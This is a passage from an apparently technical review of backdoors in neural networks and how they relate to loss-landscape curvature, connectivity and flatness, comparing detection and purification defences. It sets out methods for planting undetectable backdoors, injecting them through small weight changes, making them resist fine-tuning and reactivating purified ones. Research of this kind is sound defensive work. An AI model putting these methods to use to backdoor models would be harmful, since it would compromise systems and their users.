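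Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem whose assumptions bear directly on the idea of bad local minima. It concerns a small two-layer text classifier with outputs near −1 for one class and near +1 for the attacker's target class. The weights of the benign and backdoored models may each change by up to the same small fraction. No such change raises the benign model's output much above −0.5 on most texts of the first class, but some change raises the backdoored model's output almost to +1 on most of them.

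The theorem assumes that both models have reached a global optimum in training, and the backdoored model is still fragile in one direction. This fragility comes from the rule the model has learned, so one can't infer from it that the optimiser reached a poor local minimum.

The local learning coefficient is another measure, and it avoids some problems of the Hessian. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models whose minima are not isolated points. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the coefficient. The coefficient is d/2 for an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, however steep the bowl is, and each completely flat direction lowers it by ½. In the toy network with the loss (ab − 1)², it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although their top eigenvalues are very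 different. The coefficient measures how many independent conditions the weights have to satisfy, which is closer to the idea that a backdoored model has two things to learn. It also depends on the choice of loss, so comparing clean and backdoored models would raise the same question about labels.

### When no test of the weights can work

If widely held assumptions in cryptography are right, even a perfect measurement of curvature would miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

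The first method works for any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer when the input contains a valid one. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. But this guarantee doesn't cover people who can inspect the weights, so it doesn't rule out a test based on curvature.

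The second construction does cover the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fixes a first layer of random cosine functions and trains only a linear layer on top. An honest trainer draws the cosines' frequencies from a Gaussian distribution, while the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, where the values cluster at regular intervals. The attacker then trains the top layer honestly on the given data. Shifting an input slightly along the secret direction reverses the sign of nearly all the cosines, which reverses the model's answer.

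Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, for which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm exists. Suppose a test takes the weights and the training data, runs in a reasonable time, and outputs "backdoored" or "clean". Then

|Pr(test outputs "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − Pr(test outputs "backdoored" for a clean model)|

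must be negligible, or else the test would solve the problem. Estimating the Hessian on the training data and comparing its largest eigenvalue with a threshold is a test of this kind. So is a search for fragile directions, as long as it runs efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, on the assumption that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

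Both results assume a model whose hidden layer stays random and an attacker who controls the random draw. They don't show that an ordinary deep network with a BadNets or style backdoor is undetectable, and the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that many such networks can be detected. The proofs also establish undetectability only against people who don't know the secret. Someone who knows it can create triggered inputs, label them correctly and see that the loss is high. Defenders normally have no triggered inputs, so they can't compute this corrected loss, which may be the source of the reported sharpness.

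## Paths between backdoored and clean models

Curvature describes the loss only near a given set of weights, so checking whether a backdoored model lies in a separate basin requires measuring clean loss along paths between it and other models. The backdoored model is in a separate basin if every path to a clean model crosses high clean loss. If clean loss stays low along even one path, both models lie in the same low-loss region, and the backdoor works in only part of that region.

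### How to test for a barrier

Researchers usually start with linear interpolation between a backdoored network with weights θ₁ and a clean one with weights θ₂, and measure the clean loss, the backdoor loss and the ASR along the line. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, give the standard definition of a barrier in a loss L:

B = max over t of { L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }

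The term in square brackets interpolates linearly between the losses at the two endpoints, and the barrier B is the most that the loss along the path exceeds this interpolated value. If the clean loss is 0.01 at both endpoints and peaks at 2.3 halfway between them, the barrier is 2.29.

In the earlier table, the backdoor loss was 0.01 for the backdoored model and 6.9 for the clean one, so it must rise somewhere on any path from the backdoored model to the clean one. This rise shows only that the two models respond differently to the trigger, which we already knew.

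In the two-weight classifier from earlier, the backdoored weights were (1, 2) and the clean weights (1, 0), so the line between them is (1, 2 − 2t). Ordinary inputs have x₂ = 0, so the clean loss is constant along this line and no barrier in it separates the two models. But the ASR changes. If the x₁ values of the triggered inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, the ASR stays at 100% up to t = 0.5, then falls to 50% at t = 0.75 and zero at t = 1.

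Two models can be in the same basin even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. The toy ReLU network has zero loss at both (10, 0.1) and (1, 1). Halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the loss is (3.025 − 1)² ≈ 4.1, but the curve ab = 1 connects the two endpoints at zero loss.

To allow for this, researchers also look for curved paths. A common choice is the quadratic Bézier curve

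φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ₂

where the two ends stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts the middle point θ_m to make the average loss along the curve as low as it can. In the toy example, θ_m = (1, 0.1) keeps the loss at about 0.01 or below the whole way. Many papers put two models in different basins as soon as the straight line between them has a barrier. That is a weaker claim than saying that no low path exists at all.

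### Where training starts

An attacker who already has a clean model can find a backdoored one very close to it. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) started from trained networks and made a copy of every training example, adding the trigger and the attacker's label to the copy. They trained the networks to give that label to the copies and to match the original network's answers on everything else. After each update, they pulled every weight back to within ε of its original value.

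For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 was enough for an ASR of 99.9%. The total change was 5.7% of the size of the original weights, and clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.0%. At ε = 0.002, the ASR rose with depth, from 18% with 20 layers to 37% with 32 and 75% with 56. A small text classifier trained on film reviews reached an ASR of 100% after its weights changed by only 0.65%.

Clean accuracy fell most under the tightest limits, so the closest backdoored weights weren't quite the best ones. For the 20-layer network, clean accuracy was 86.8% at ε = 0.002 and 90.2% with no limit, compared with 91.5% originally. Even with no limit, the weights moved by only 9%. Garg and colleagues didn't measure the loss between the old and new weights. The short distance makes a barrier less likely, but even a 5% move could cross a narrow ridge of high loss.

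In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) noticed that a clean network trained further on poisoned data nearly always settled close to where it had started, even without a limit on how far its weights could move. In their plots of clean test loss for CIFAR-10 networks, these backdoored networks were in the same low-loss region as the original, while a backdoored network trained from scratch was in a different one.

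Their explanation begins with the formula that Cinà and colleagues used, in which a small amount of poison moves the weights in the direction −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g the gradient of the backdoor loss. Suppose the backdoor works once its loss has fallen by Δ. The distance this takes is then at most about

Δ / (‖g‖ cos φ)

where φ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. With Δ = 5, ‖g‖ = 50 and cos φ = 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be short when the trigger is strong and sits where ordinary data hardly vary, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. The estimate uses slopes and curvatures at the clean weights only, so it is rough for a loss that falls from about 7 to nearly zero.

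The second part of Zhang and colleagues' explanation concerns how long SGD takes to reach and leave a minimum. They take from earlier theory that the logarithm of the time needed to reach a minimum grows with the distance to it, so SGD finds a nearby backdoored minimum long before a remote one. The time needed to leave grows with the depth of the basin and shrinks with its curvature. They then assume that the curvature is low, because modern optimisers tend to find flat minima. On this account, a backdoored model stays in its minimum because the minimum is flat, which is the opposite of what Karim and colleagues propose. The flatness is assumed rather than measured, and one can easily build a plausible explanation on either premise.

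The starting point alone could explain the result for the network trained from scratch, even though that result looks like better evidence for a separate basin. Garipov and colleagues found high barriers between clean networks trained from separate starts. A fair comparison needs to include the barrier between two clean networks from different starts, measured in the same way, as a control.

### The order and number of the units

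Some of the barrier between separately trained networks comes from the order of their units. For example, a network with two ReLU units might output max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network with different weights but the same outputs. This property is called permutation symmetry. If the weights of the two versions are averaged, both outgoing weights become 0, the average of 1 and −1, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before testing the straight line between them.

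Reordering doesn't always help. Ito and colleagues recount that for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, earlier researchers couldn't lower the barrier enough until they gave the network 32 times as many units per layer. At that width, Ito and colleagues found, reordering is unnecessary. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks produced a network only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the difference was 1.3 points. The loss barrier was also small, below 0.1, but only after they rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's confidence. None of these networks had a backdoor. Whether two networks trained on the same data seem to share a basin can therefore depend on their width.

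The reason they give has an odd consequence for backdoors. In wide networks with L layers, the output at a mixture of a share λ of one network and 1 − λ of the other is approximately

λ^L × (first network's output) + (1 − λ)^L × (second network's output)

With 20 layers and λ = 0.6, the first network counts 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 times as much as the second. If the rule also held for a backdoored and a clean network, the ASR would drop from high to low near the middle of the path, while clean accuracy stayed level. The backdoor loss would rise steeply there, although the clean loss had no barrier.

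### Networks that rely on different cues

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* examines whether a path of low loss connects models that solve a task in different ways. It counts two models as mechanistically similar if their losses are unaffected by the same changes to the input. In the main experiment, one ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position indicated the class, and another on the same images without boxes. Randomising the box's position greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's.

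The straight line between the two networks had a loss barrier, even after the units were reordered, but a curved path with low loss was easy to find. The way the network made its predictions changed along that path, so accuracy stayed high on the kind of images used to train the path but not on all the altered versions. One would expect this if the two networks lay in a single connected region of low loss where networks in different parts behave differently.

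From such results, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* concludes that two networks must rely on different mechanisms if, after allowing for symmetries, no straight path between them keeps the loss low. The narrow ResNet-20s make this hard to apply, since reordering their units still left a loss barrier between networks trained on the same clean data. Nor does a low-loss straight path show that two networks share a mechanism. In the two-weight classifier, the loss on clean data is constant along the line between a model that uses the trigger and one that ignores it.

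A backdoored network also differs from the network that relied on boxes, which could classify every training image by its box without using the objects in the picture. A trigger is absent from most training images, so a backdoored network has to learn the ordinary features too. It may therefore have much more in common with a clean network than the two ResNet-18s had with each other.

### Clean paths out of backdoored models

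In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the most direct evidence that no barrier of high loss separates backdoored models from clean ones. They trained two networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the corner, and joined them with a Bézier curve. They trained the curve's middle point on between 50 and 2,500 clean images. The attack success rate was at least 98% at both ends of the curve, but close to zero almost everywhere between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9.

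At t = 0.1 the formula for the curve gives the first backdoored model a weight of 81%, the trained middle point 18% and the second backdoored model 1%. A fairly small share of the middle point was thus enough to disable the backdoor. The table compares models near one end of the curve with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images:

| Dataset and network | Clean images | Curve: clean accuracy | Curve: ASR | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR |
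|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

With 2,500 clean images, the VGG on the curve was as accurate as the backdoored networks at the ends, which scored 85% and 87%, so the path out of the backdoored region didn't pass through high loss on clean data. With fewer images, clean accuracy fell, but it also fell on curves between two networks without backdoors, so the likely cause is a shortage of data. Models some way from the ends also classified triggered images correctly about as often as clean ones.

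Random changes to the weights had no such effect. Zhao and colleagues added noise to each weight, about as large as the difference between the two end models. The noisy VGGs classified about 21% of clean images correctly and still had an ASR above 90%. A ruined network that puts nearly everything in the attacker's class would give similar numbers, so these results don't establish that the backdoor is sturdier than the ordinary task.

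Their test against an informed attacker reveals more about the shape of the region. The attacker trains a whole curve on poisoned data, including its ends, until every model on it has the backdoor, then releases only the two end models. The defender joins them with a new curve trained on clean images, and most models between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 lose the backdoor. With 2,500 images, one of these models had a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 3.8%. Since the same two models can be joined with or without keeping the backdoor along the way, the result supports the picture of one region of low clean loss with a backdoored part inside it.

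Training a path on clean data can lead away from the backdoor, but isn't guaranteed to. Clean loss is low on both curves and the clean images don't favour the second, so the defender's success depends on where training happens to put the middle point.

### Purified models that stay close

A model can also leave the backdoored region but remain close to it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that five existing defences had purified and retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images. These included triggered images with the attacker's label, but fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 images when 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned.

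The backdoors returned quickly with retraining. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by an average of about 82 percentage points after Wu and Wang's neuron pruning, and by about 85 after one of the fine-tuning defences. Clean networks given the same retraining didn't learn the backdoor. Neither did networks that Min and colleagues had purified using the real trigger and correct labels, a method that a defender could seldom use. For a ResNet-18 with 5% poison, the purified networks' average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

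An attacker may not need to change the weights to reactivate a backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a generator to add faint patterns to triggered images, imitating the effect of the retraining. On purified CIFAR-10 networks, these patterns raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. They didn't work on clean networks, which suggests that they depend on something left over from the backdoor.

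To explain the difference, Min and colleagues interpolated between each backdoored network and its purified version. For the network purified with the real trigger, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mix. For the others, it rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half. These percentages depend on how far the purified network is from the backdoored one. If the ASR collapses at a distance of 1 from the backdoored network, that point is halfway to a purified network at a distance of 2, but only a fifth of the way to one at a distance of 5. Min and colleagues conclude that most defences stop too soon.

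They also conclude that backdoored and purified networks lie in separate loss basins, but the plots can't establish this. They plot the backdoor error, the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, which has to be near 0 at the backdoored end and near 1 at the purified end. If the error is still near 1 at t = 0.2, the formula for B gives about 0.8, because the ramp is only at 0.2 there. But starting from the purified end, the error stays flat and then drops, without ever rising. Separate basins would require a barrier in the clean loss, and Pham and colleagues found that loss to be flat on the line from an ordinary backdoored network to its fine-tuned version.

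Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the purified model further away. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W the current ones. Each update computes the gradient at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored model and applies it to W:

W′ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

W ← W − α∇L(W′)

The loss uses clean images and triggered images, all with their correct labels. The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so an existing method reconstructs an approximate one from the backdoored network. The update resembles SAM, but it steps towards the backdoored model instead of in the steepest uphill direction. The backdoor may still partly work at W′ after it has stopped working at W, so the gradient at W′ can continue to weaken it when ordinary training would have no error left to correct.

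For the ResNet-18 with 5% poison, the method reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining raised the ASR from 1.6% to 7.5%. A larger ρ generally gave more protection but lowered clean accuracy.

Distance may not be the reason both methods resisted retraining. They also taught the network to give triggered images their correct labels, and that training alone might explain the resistance. However, one of the five older defences uses the same reconstructed triggers with correct labels, and its network still regained the backdoor, so the extra step along the path seems to matter.

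### Using a reordered copy

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found that the curve method of Zhao and colleagues often fails when the defender has only one backdoored model. In that case the defender fine-tunes the model slightly and uses the original and the fine-tuned copy as the two ends of the curve. These are so close together that the whole curve can stay in the backdoored region of weight space. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images as clean data, the method reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 88.7% to 7.6%, but left that of Blend at 99.0%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it left even BadNets at 99.7%.

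Peng and colleagues make a more distant second end out of the model itself:

1. Reorder the units of a copy so that the activity in each layer differs as much as possible from the original's. The copy still computes the same function, backdoor included.
2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the model at t = 0.4. It has largely lost the backdoor, but some clean accuracy too.
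3. Reorder that model's units to match the original as closely as possible.
4. Train a second curve from the original to the reordered model, again on clean images, and take the model at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat, for three rounds in all.

The first curve shows that a barrier can have little to do with a backdoor. Its two ends compute the same function, but the clean loss rises between them even after the curve is trained. This rise can only come from the order of the units and the small amount of data available for finding a better curve.

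The method comes with a theorem that compares curves from one network to two others, assuming, among other things, that corresponding layers have weights of equal size. If the activity in every layer of the first network is closer to the second's than to the third's, the upper bound on average loss along the curve to the second is no greater than the bound for the third. Reordering the copy to be as different as possible therefore raises the bound. But a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss, since bounds of 5 and 50 are both compatible with a loss of 0.1. The bound also rises for clean images, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The difference is that the defender trains the curve on clean images and not on images with the backdoor trigger, and the theorem doesn't show that this is enough to remove the backdoor.

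The experiments are more persuasive. The method brought the ASR below 15%, the threshold that Peng and colleagues set for success, in every attack they tried on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the smaller ImageNet. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 88.7% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.2%. Clean accuracy fell further in some other tests, such as from 84.9% to 75.9% against Blend on ImageNet with 1% poison. The method also worked against attackers who prepared for it by training a backdoored curve in advance.

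Pham and colleagues designed one of the attacks to trap fine-tuning in a flat region. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the curve method of Zhao and colleagues left its attack success rate at 91.8%, while the method with the reordered copy reduced it to 1.1% at a clean accuracy of 91.0%. A defender can therefore remove even a backdoor made to resist fine-tuning if the search starts from somewhere else.

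## What happens when the minimum is made flatter

Clean loss can stay low along a path from a backdoored model to a clean one, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always follow that path. Some defenders try to make it do so by training for flatness. Their results test the bad-minimum idea better than curvature measurements do, because the defenders change the flatness and observe the effect on the backdoor. Other researchers have instead flattened the region around a backdoor before anyone tries to remove it.

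### Fine-tuning with SAM

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts from a case where plain fine-tuning failed to remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues gave a PreAct-ResNet18 network a Blend backdoor, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean images amounting to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and the weights hardly changed. They think the weights moved so little because the network already fitted the clean images, which made the gradients too small.

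They also measured how involved each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer was in the backdoor, by comparing its activity on clean images with its activity on the same images with a trigger. In all ten attacks they tried, units whose activity changed more tended to have larger weights.

Their defence, FT-SAM, fine-tunes on clean images with a version of SAM that allows larger weights to move further. It looks for weights w that minimise

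max over ε of L_clean(w + ε), where √(Σᵢ (εᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

To a first approximation, the worst change εᵢ is proportional to wᵢ²gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to wᵢ. If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large, SAM moves the larger one four times as far before computing its second gradient.

Across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 38.8%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%, but all of that rise came from two clean-label attacks, whose networks started at about 84.5% and ended at about 91%. For the other eight attacks, clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point on average.

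Plain fine-tuning was enough against some attacks, leaving an ASR of 1.7% for BadNets and 1.3% for the warping attack WaNet. Adding SAM helped against others, such as one with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 93.9% and FT-SAM left 3.8%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's success to smaller weights. FT-SAM shrank the weights overall, and most of all in the units that responded most to the trigger. It also produced much larger gradients than plain fine-tuning, especially for those units. This explanation is based on measurements of weights and gradients rather than curvature. It is consistent with experiments by Cinà and colleagues, in which a strong penalty on large weights kept simple models from learning a backdoor at all.

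SAM can't remove every backdoor, though. In the two-weight classifier from earlier, the clean loss doesn't depend on w₂, the weight that carries the backdoor. The gradient along w₂ is zero everywhere, so SAM leaves w₂ at 2 and the backdoor keeps working. FT-SAM's success therefore suggests that in real networks, the weights that carry a backdoor also affect the loss on clean images.

### A penalty on curvature

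Karim and colleagues set out to reduce curvature itself. Ideally, they would add the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to the clean loss and minimise the sum, but computing that eigenvalue at every step would take too long. They replace it with the trace of the Hessian, and then replace that with the trace of the Fisher information matrix F, which is much cheaper to compute:

Tr(F) = average over the clean images of ‖∇ log p‖²

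Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The full objective is

L_clean(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σᵢ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

where θ̄ are the backdoored weights and F̄ᵢ is the average squared derivative of log p with respect to weight i, measured once at θ̄. The last term holds in place the weights that matter most for clean images and lets the others move more freely. The constants η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties.

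Both replacements are approximate. The trace is an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue only if no sizeable negative eigenvalues offset it. In the earlier toy example with the correct label restored, the largest eigenvalue was 1.123 and the trace was only 0.141. This should matter little near a minimum of the clean loss.

Replacing the Hessian with F is more of a problem when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The squared derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds is 0.01² = 0.0001, while the second derivative of the loss is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Raising the probability to 0.999 makes the squared derivative a hundred times smaller but the second derivative only about ten times smaller. Training can therefore lower the penalty a great deal just by making the network more confident on clean images, which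 the ordinary loss already rewards.

Karim and colleagues get most of their results with a faster version of the method, which decomposes each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, then fine-tunes only the strengths. For one convolutional layer, this leaves 256 numbers to train instead of 819,200.

They tested 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 1% of the training images. The Fisher penalty lowered the ASR by 95.86 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 2.28. In their own runs of FT-SAM, the ASR fell by 94.29 points and clean accuracy by 4.53. So the two defences removed backdoors about equally well, and the Fisher method cost half as much accuracy. (Part of that advantage may come from how they ran FT-SAM. When Zhu and colleagues gave it 1% of the training images, average clean accuracy was 90.4%, less than a point below where it started.)

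The Fisher method needs very little data. With ten clean images, one from each class, it reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 7.4% and kept clean accuracy at 83.8%. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 10.5% with the same images, but its clean accuracy was only 74.1%.

### How much the penalty contributes

These results show that the whole procedure works. To find out whether flattening is the reason, we need to know what happens without it. Karim and colleagues ran their method again with the curvature penalty removed and everything else kept. The table gives the ASR for the eight attacks they compared:

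| Attack | Before | Without the curvature penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 100% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| TrojanNet | 100% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| CLB (clean-label) | 100% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| SIG | 100% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| LIRA (faint, learned trigger) | 99.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On average, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 4.6% without the penalty and to 1.5% with it. Something else therefore caused about 95 points of the 98-point drop. The penalty removed two-thirds of what was left, but it can hardly be the main reason these backdoors disappeared.

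Karim and colleagues also report results for plain fine-tuning, with neither penalty and with all the weights free to change. It left an ASR between 3.0% and 8.7% for the seven attacks they list. Across 12 attacks, it restored the correct label on 76% of triggered images, compared with 79% for the Fisher method. In a different kind of attack, triggered by a particular combination of objects in a photograph, plain fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 86.4% to 19.3%, compared with 17.9% for FT-SAM and 16.1% for the Fisher method.

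But the figures for plain fine-tuning are hard to trust. For Blend on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues report that it left an ASR of 4.8%, while Zhu and colleagues found 88.0% with the same architecture, share of poison, learning rate and number of clean images. Three of the seven ASRs that Karim and colleagues give for plain fine-tuning also match their ASRs for neuron pruning to two decimal places, so there may be a copying error. If the true figure for Blend is near 5%, plain fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor, and flattening the minimum can add little. If it is near 88%, SAM is responsible for nearly all of the reduction in ASR against this attack, and how it achieves this still has to be explained.

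### Flatness as a by-product

Backdoored networks also end up much flatter after a defence that has no curvature penalty. Karim and colleagues measured networks that they had treated with Wu and Wang's neuron pruning:

| Attack | Largest eigenvalue before | After pruning | After the Fisher method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Blend | 715.5 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| TrojanNet | 616.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
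| Dynamic | 564.2 | 11.3 | 1.2 |

They take this as support for their hypothesis, since the flatter networks also had the lower ASR. But their benign network, which had never had a backdoor, had a largest eigenvalue of 20.1. That made it sharper than all eight treated networks, which still had ASRs of up to 8.7%. So flatness doesn't rank these networks by how well they are protected.

Pruning isn't a completely independent test either, because Wu and Wang remove the neurons whose perturbation raises the clean loss most, and removing them probably makes the minimum flatter. A defence that doesn't involve perturbations would be a better comparison.

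It is also possible that flattening results from removing the backdoor. If the measured loss includes triggered images with their correct labels, as the 2024 paper describes, then a network that stops responding to the trigger starts to fit those images, and much of the curvature they add to the loss disappears. The paper's training curves show the attack success rate and the curvature falling together during purification, as we would expect whichever caused the other.

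### Learning rate and distance

Any defence that fine-tunes a network also changes its weights by some distance, and the learning rate affects how far they go. Pham and colleagues show how much this matters. As part of their comparison, they fine-tuned networks with ordinary backdoors at two learning rates, and also with SAM at the lower rate. The table gives the ASR that remained:

| Dataset and attack | Plain, rate 0.005 | Plain, rate 0.01 | SAM, rate 0.005 |
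|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 14.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 58.3% | 8.5% | 33.1% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 93.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 52.7% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

At the same learning rate, SAM always removed more of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning. But doubling the learning rate of plain fine-tuning had about the same effect, and a larger one for Blend, even though this adds no term for flatness. SAM preserved more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, accuracy was 90.3% after SAM and 88.7% after plain fine-tuning at the higher rate.

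A higher learning rate can flatten a minimum by itself, because gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. For the BadNets network with a largest eigenvalue of 573.8, this limit corresponds to a learning rate of 0.0035, or 0.0066 with the usual amount of momentum. Karim and colleagues started their purification at 0.01. If 573.8 is the curvature of the clean loss, plain fine-tuning at that rate would push the network out of its minimum and towards flatter ground without any penalty. (If the figure comes partly from triggered images, this doesn't follow, because the defender doesn't train on them.)

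The learning rate had dropped to 0.0001 by the end of the attacker's training, so purification restarted it a hundred times higher, at 0.01. Such a large increase may remove a backdoor simply because it moves the network's weights a long way.

SAM might also work by moving the weights further. Zhu and colleagues found much larger gradients with SAM than with plain fine-tuning, and larger gradients mean larger steps at the same learning rate. Min and colleagues had some success with path-aware purification, which pushes the model away from its backdoored weights without aiming for flatness. One way to separate the effects of distance and flatness would be to run plain fine-tuning until the weights have changed as much as they do under SAM. If the ASR were then the same, distance would be enough to explain the result. The Fisher method could be tested the same way, by comparing runs with and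 without the penalty at equal distance.

All these defences also train on clean data with correct labels. Without it, nothing would keep the network accurate under a flatness penalty, and a network that gives the same output for every image can be extremely flat. So we can learn from the experiments what flattening adds to training on clean data, but not what it would do by itself.

### A flat network that keeps its backdoor

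If a backdoor depended on a sharp minimum, a network trained to reach a flat minimum shouldn't be able to hold a backdoor. Karim and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker use the curvature penalty. The penalty made the backdoor harder to plant, but the ASR was still 76.0% at the strongest setting.

They then purified these networks with their own method, and it worked less well the harder the attacker had pressed for flatness:

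| Strength of the attacker's penalty | ASR before purification | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.9% | 89.3% |
| 0.05 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 85.7% |

The flattest network had the weakest backdoor before purification and the strongest afterwards. About 2% of the original ASR survived purification when the attacker used no penalty, and about 9% survived with the largest penalty. The defence still removed most of the backdoor in every case, and the table covers only one attack. But if sharpness kept a backdoor in place, we would expect the opposite trend.

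### Flattening the backdoor's surroundings

Pham and colleagues took the attacker's side and, as described earlier, used SAM to place backdoors in flat regions. The comparison that isolates the effect of flatness uses an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, with and without flattening during training:

| Defence | ASR left, ordinary training | ASR left, flatter training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, lower rate | 14.1% | 28.6% |
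| Plain fine-tuning, higher rate | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 2.5% | 99.99% |

Flattening alone helped the backdoor a little against gentle fine-tuning and hardly at all against two other defences, but it was decisive against SAM. One possible reason is that SAM gets its large gradients from nearby weights where the clean loss is higher. If the loss is low all around, the gradient at those weights is about as small as at the current ones, so the network barely changes. That doesn't explain why plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate removed most of the backdoor, so it would be good to repeat the experiment over several runs.

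Their complete method adds other measures to keep the network from forgetting the backdoor, and with it the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed close to 100% after every fine-tuning defence they tried. When they left the flattening out of one version of the method, the ASR fell to 6.1% after SAM and to 40.5% after plain fine-tuning at the higher rate. Flatness therefore helped the backdoor persist, but it wasn't the only cause.

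Pham and colleagues offer the interpolations described earlier as evidence about the landscape. The ASR stays high all the way from their backdoored network to its fine-tuned version, but the plots don't show how far apart the two networks are. The horizontal axis always runs from 0 to 1, so the line would also be level if fine-tuning had barely moved the weights. This is a real possibility, because Pham and colleagues found that their networks had much smaller gradients than ordinary backdoored ones early in fine-tuning. The backdoor may have survived because the region around it was wide, because the weights didn't move far, or for both reasons.

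Another of their results suggests that flatness helps a network keep whatever it has learned. They repeated the experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 10,000 training images. Fine-tuning an ordinary BadNets network with SAM reduced its ASR from 99.4% to 6.8%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 89.7% to 37.1%, so the defence severely damaged the network's normal performance along with the backdoor. Networks trained with four versions of the method for resisting fine-tuning kept a clean accuracy of 82% to 84% and an ASR of 77% to 88%. This fits the guess, based on O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuned language models, that a flatter model might keep its backdoor along with its other abilities.

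### Narrow basins in language models

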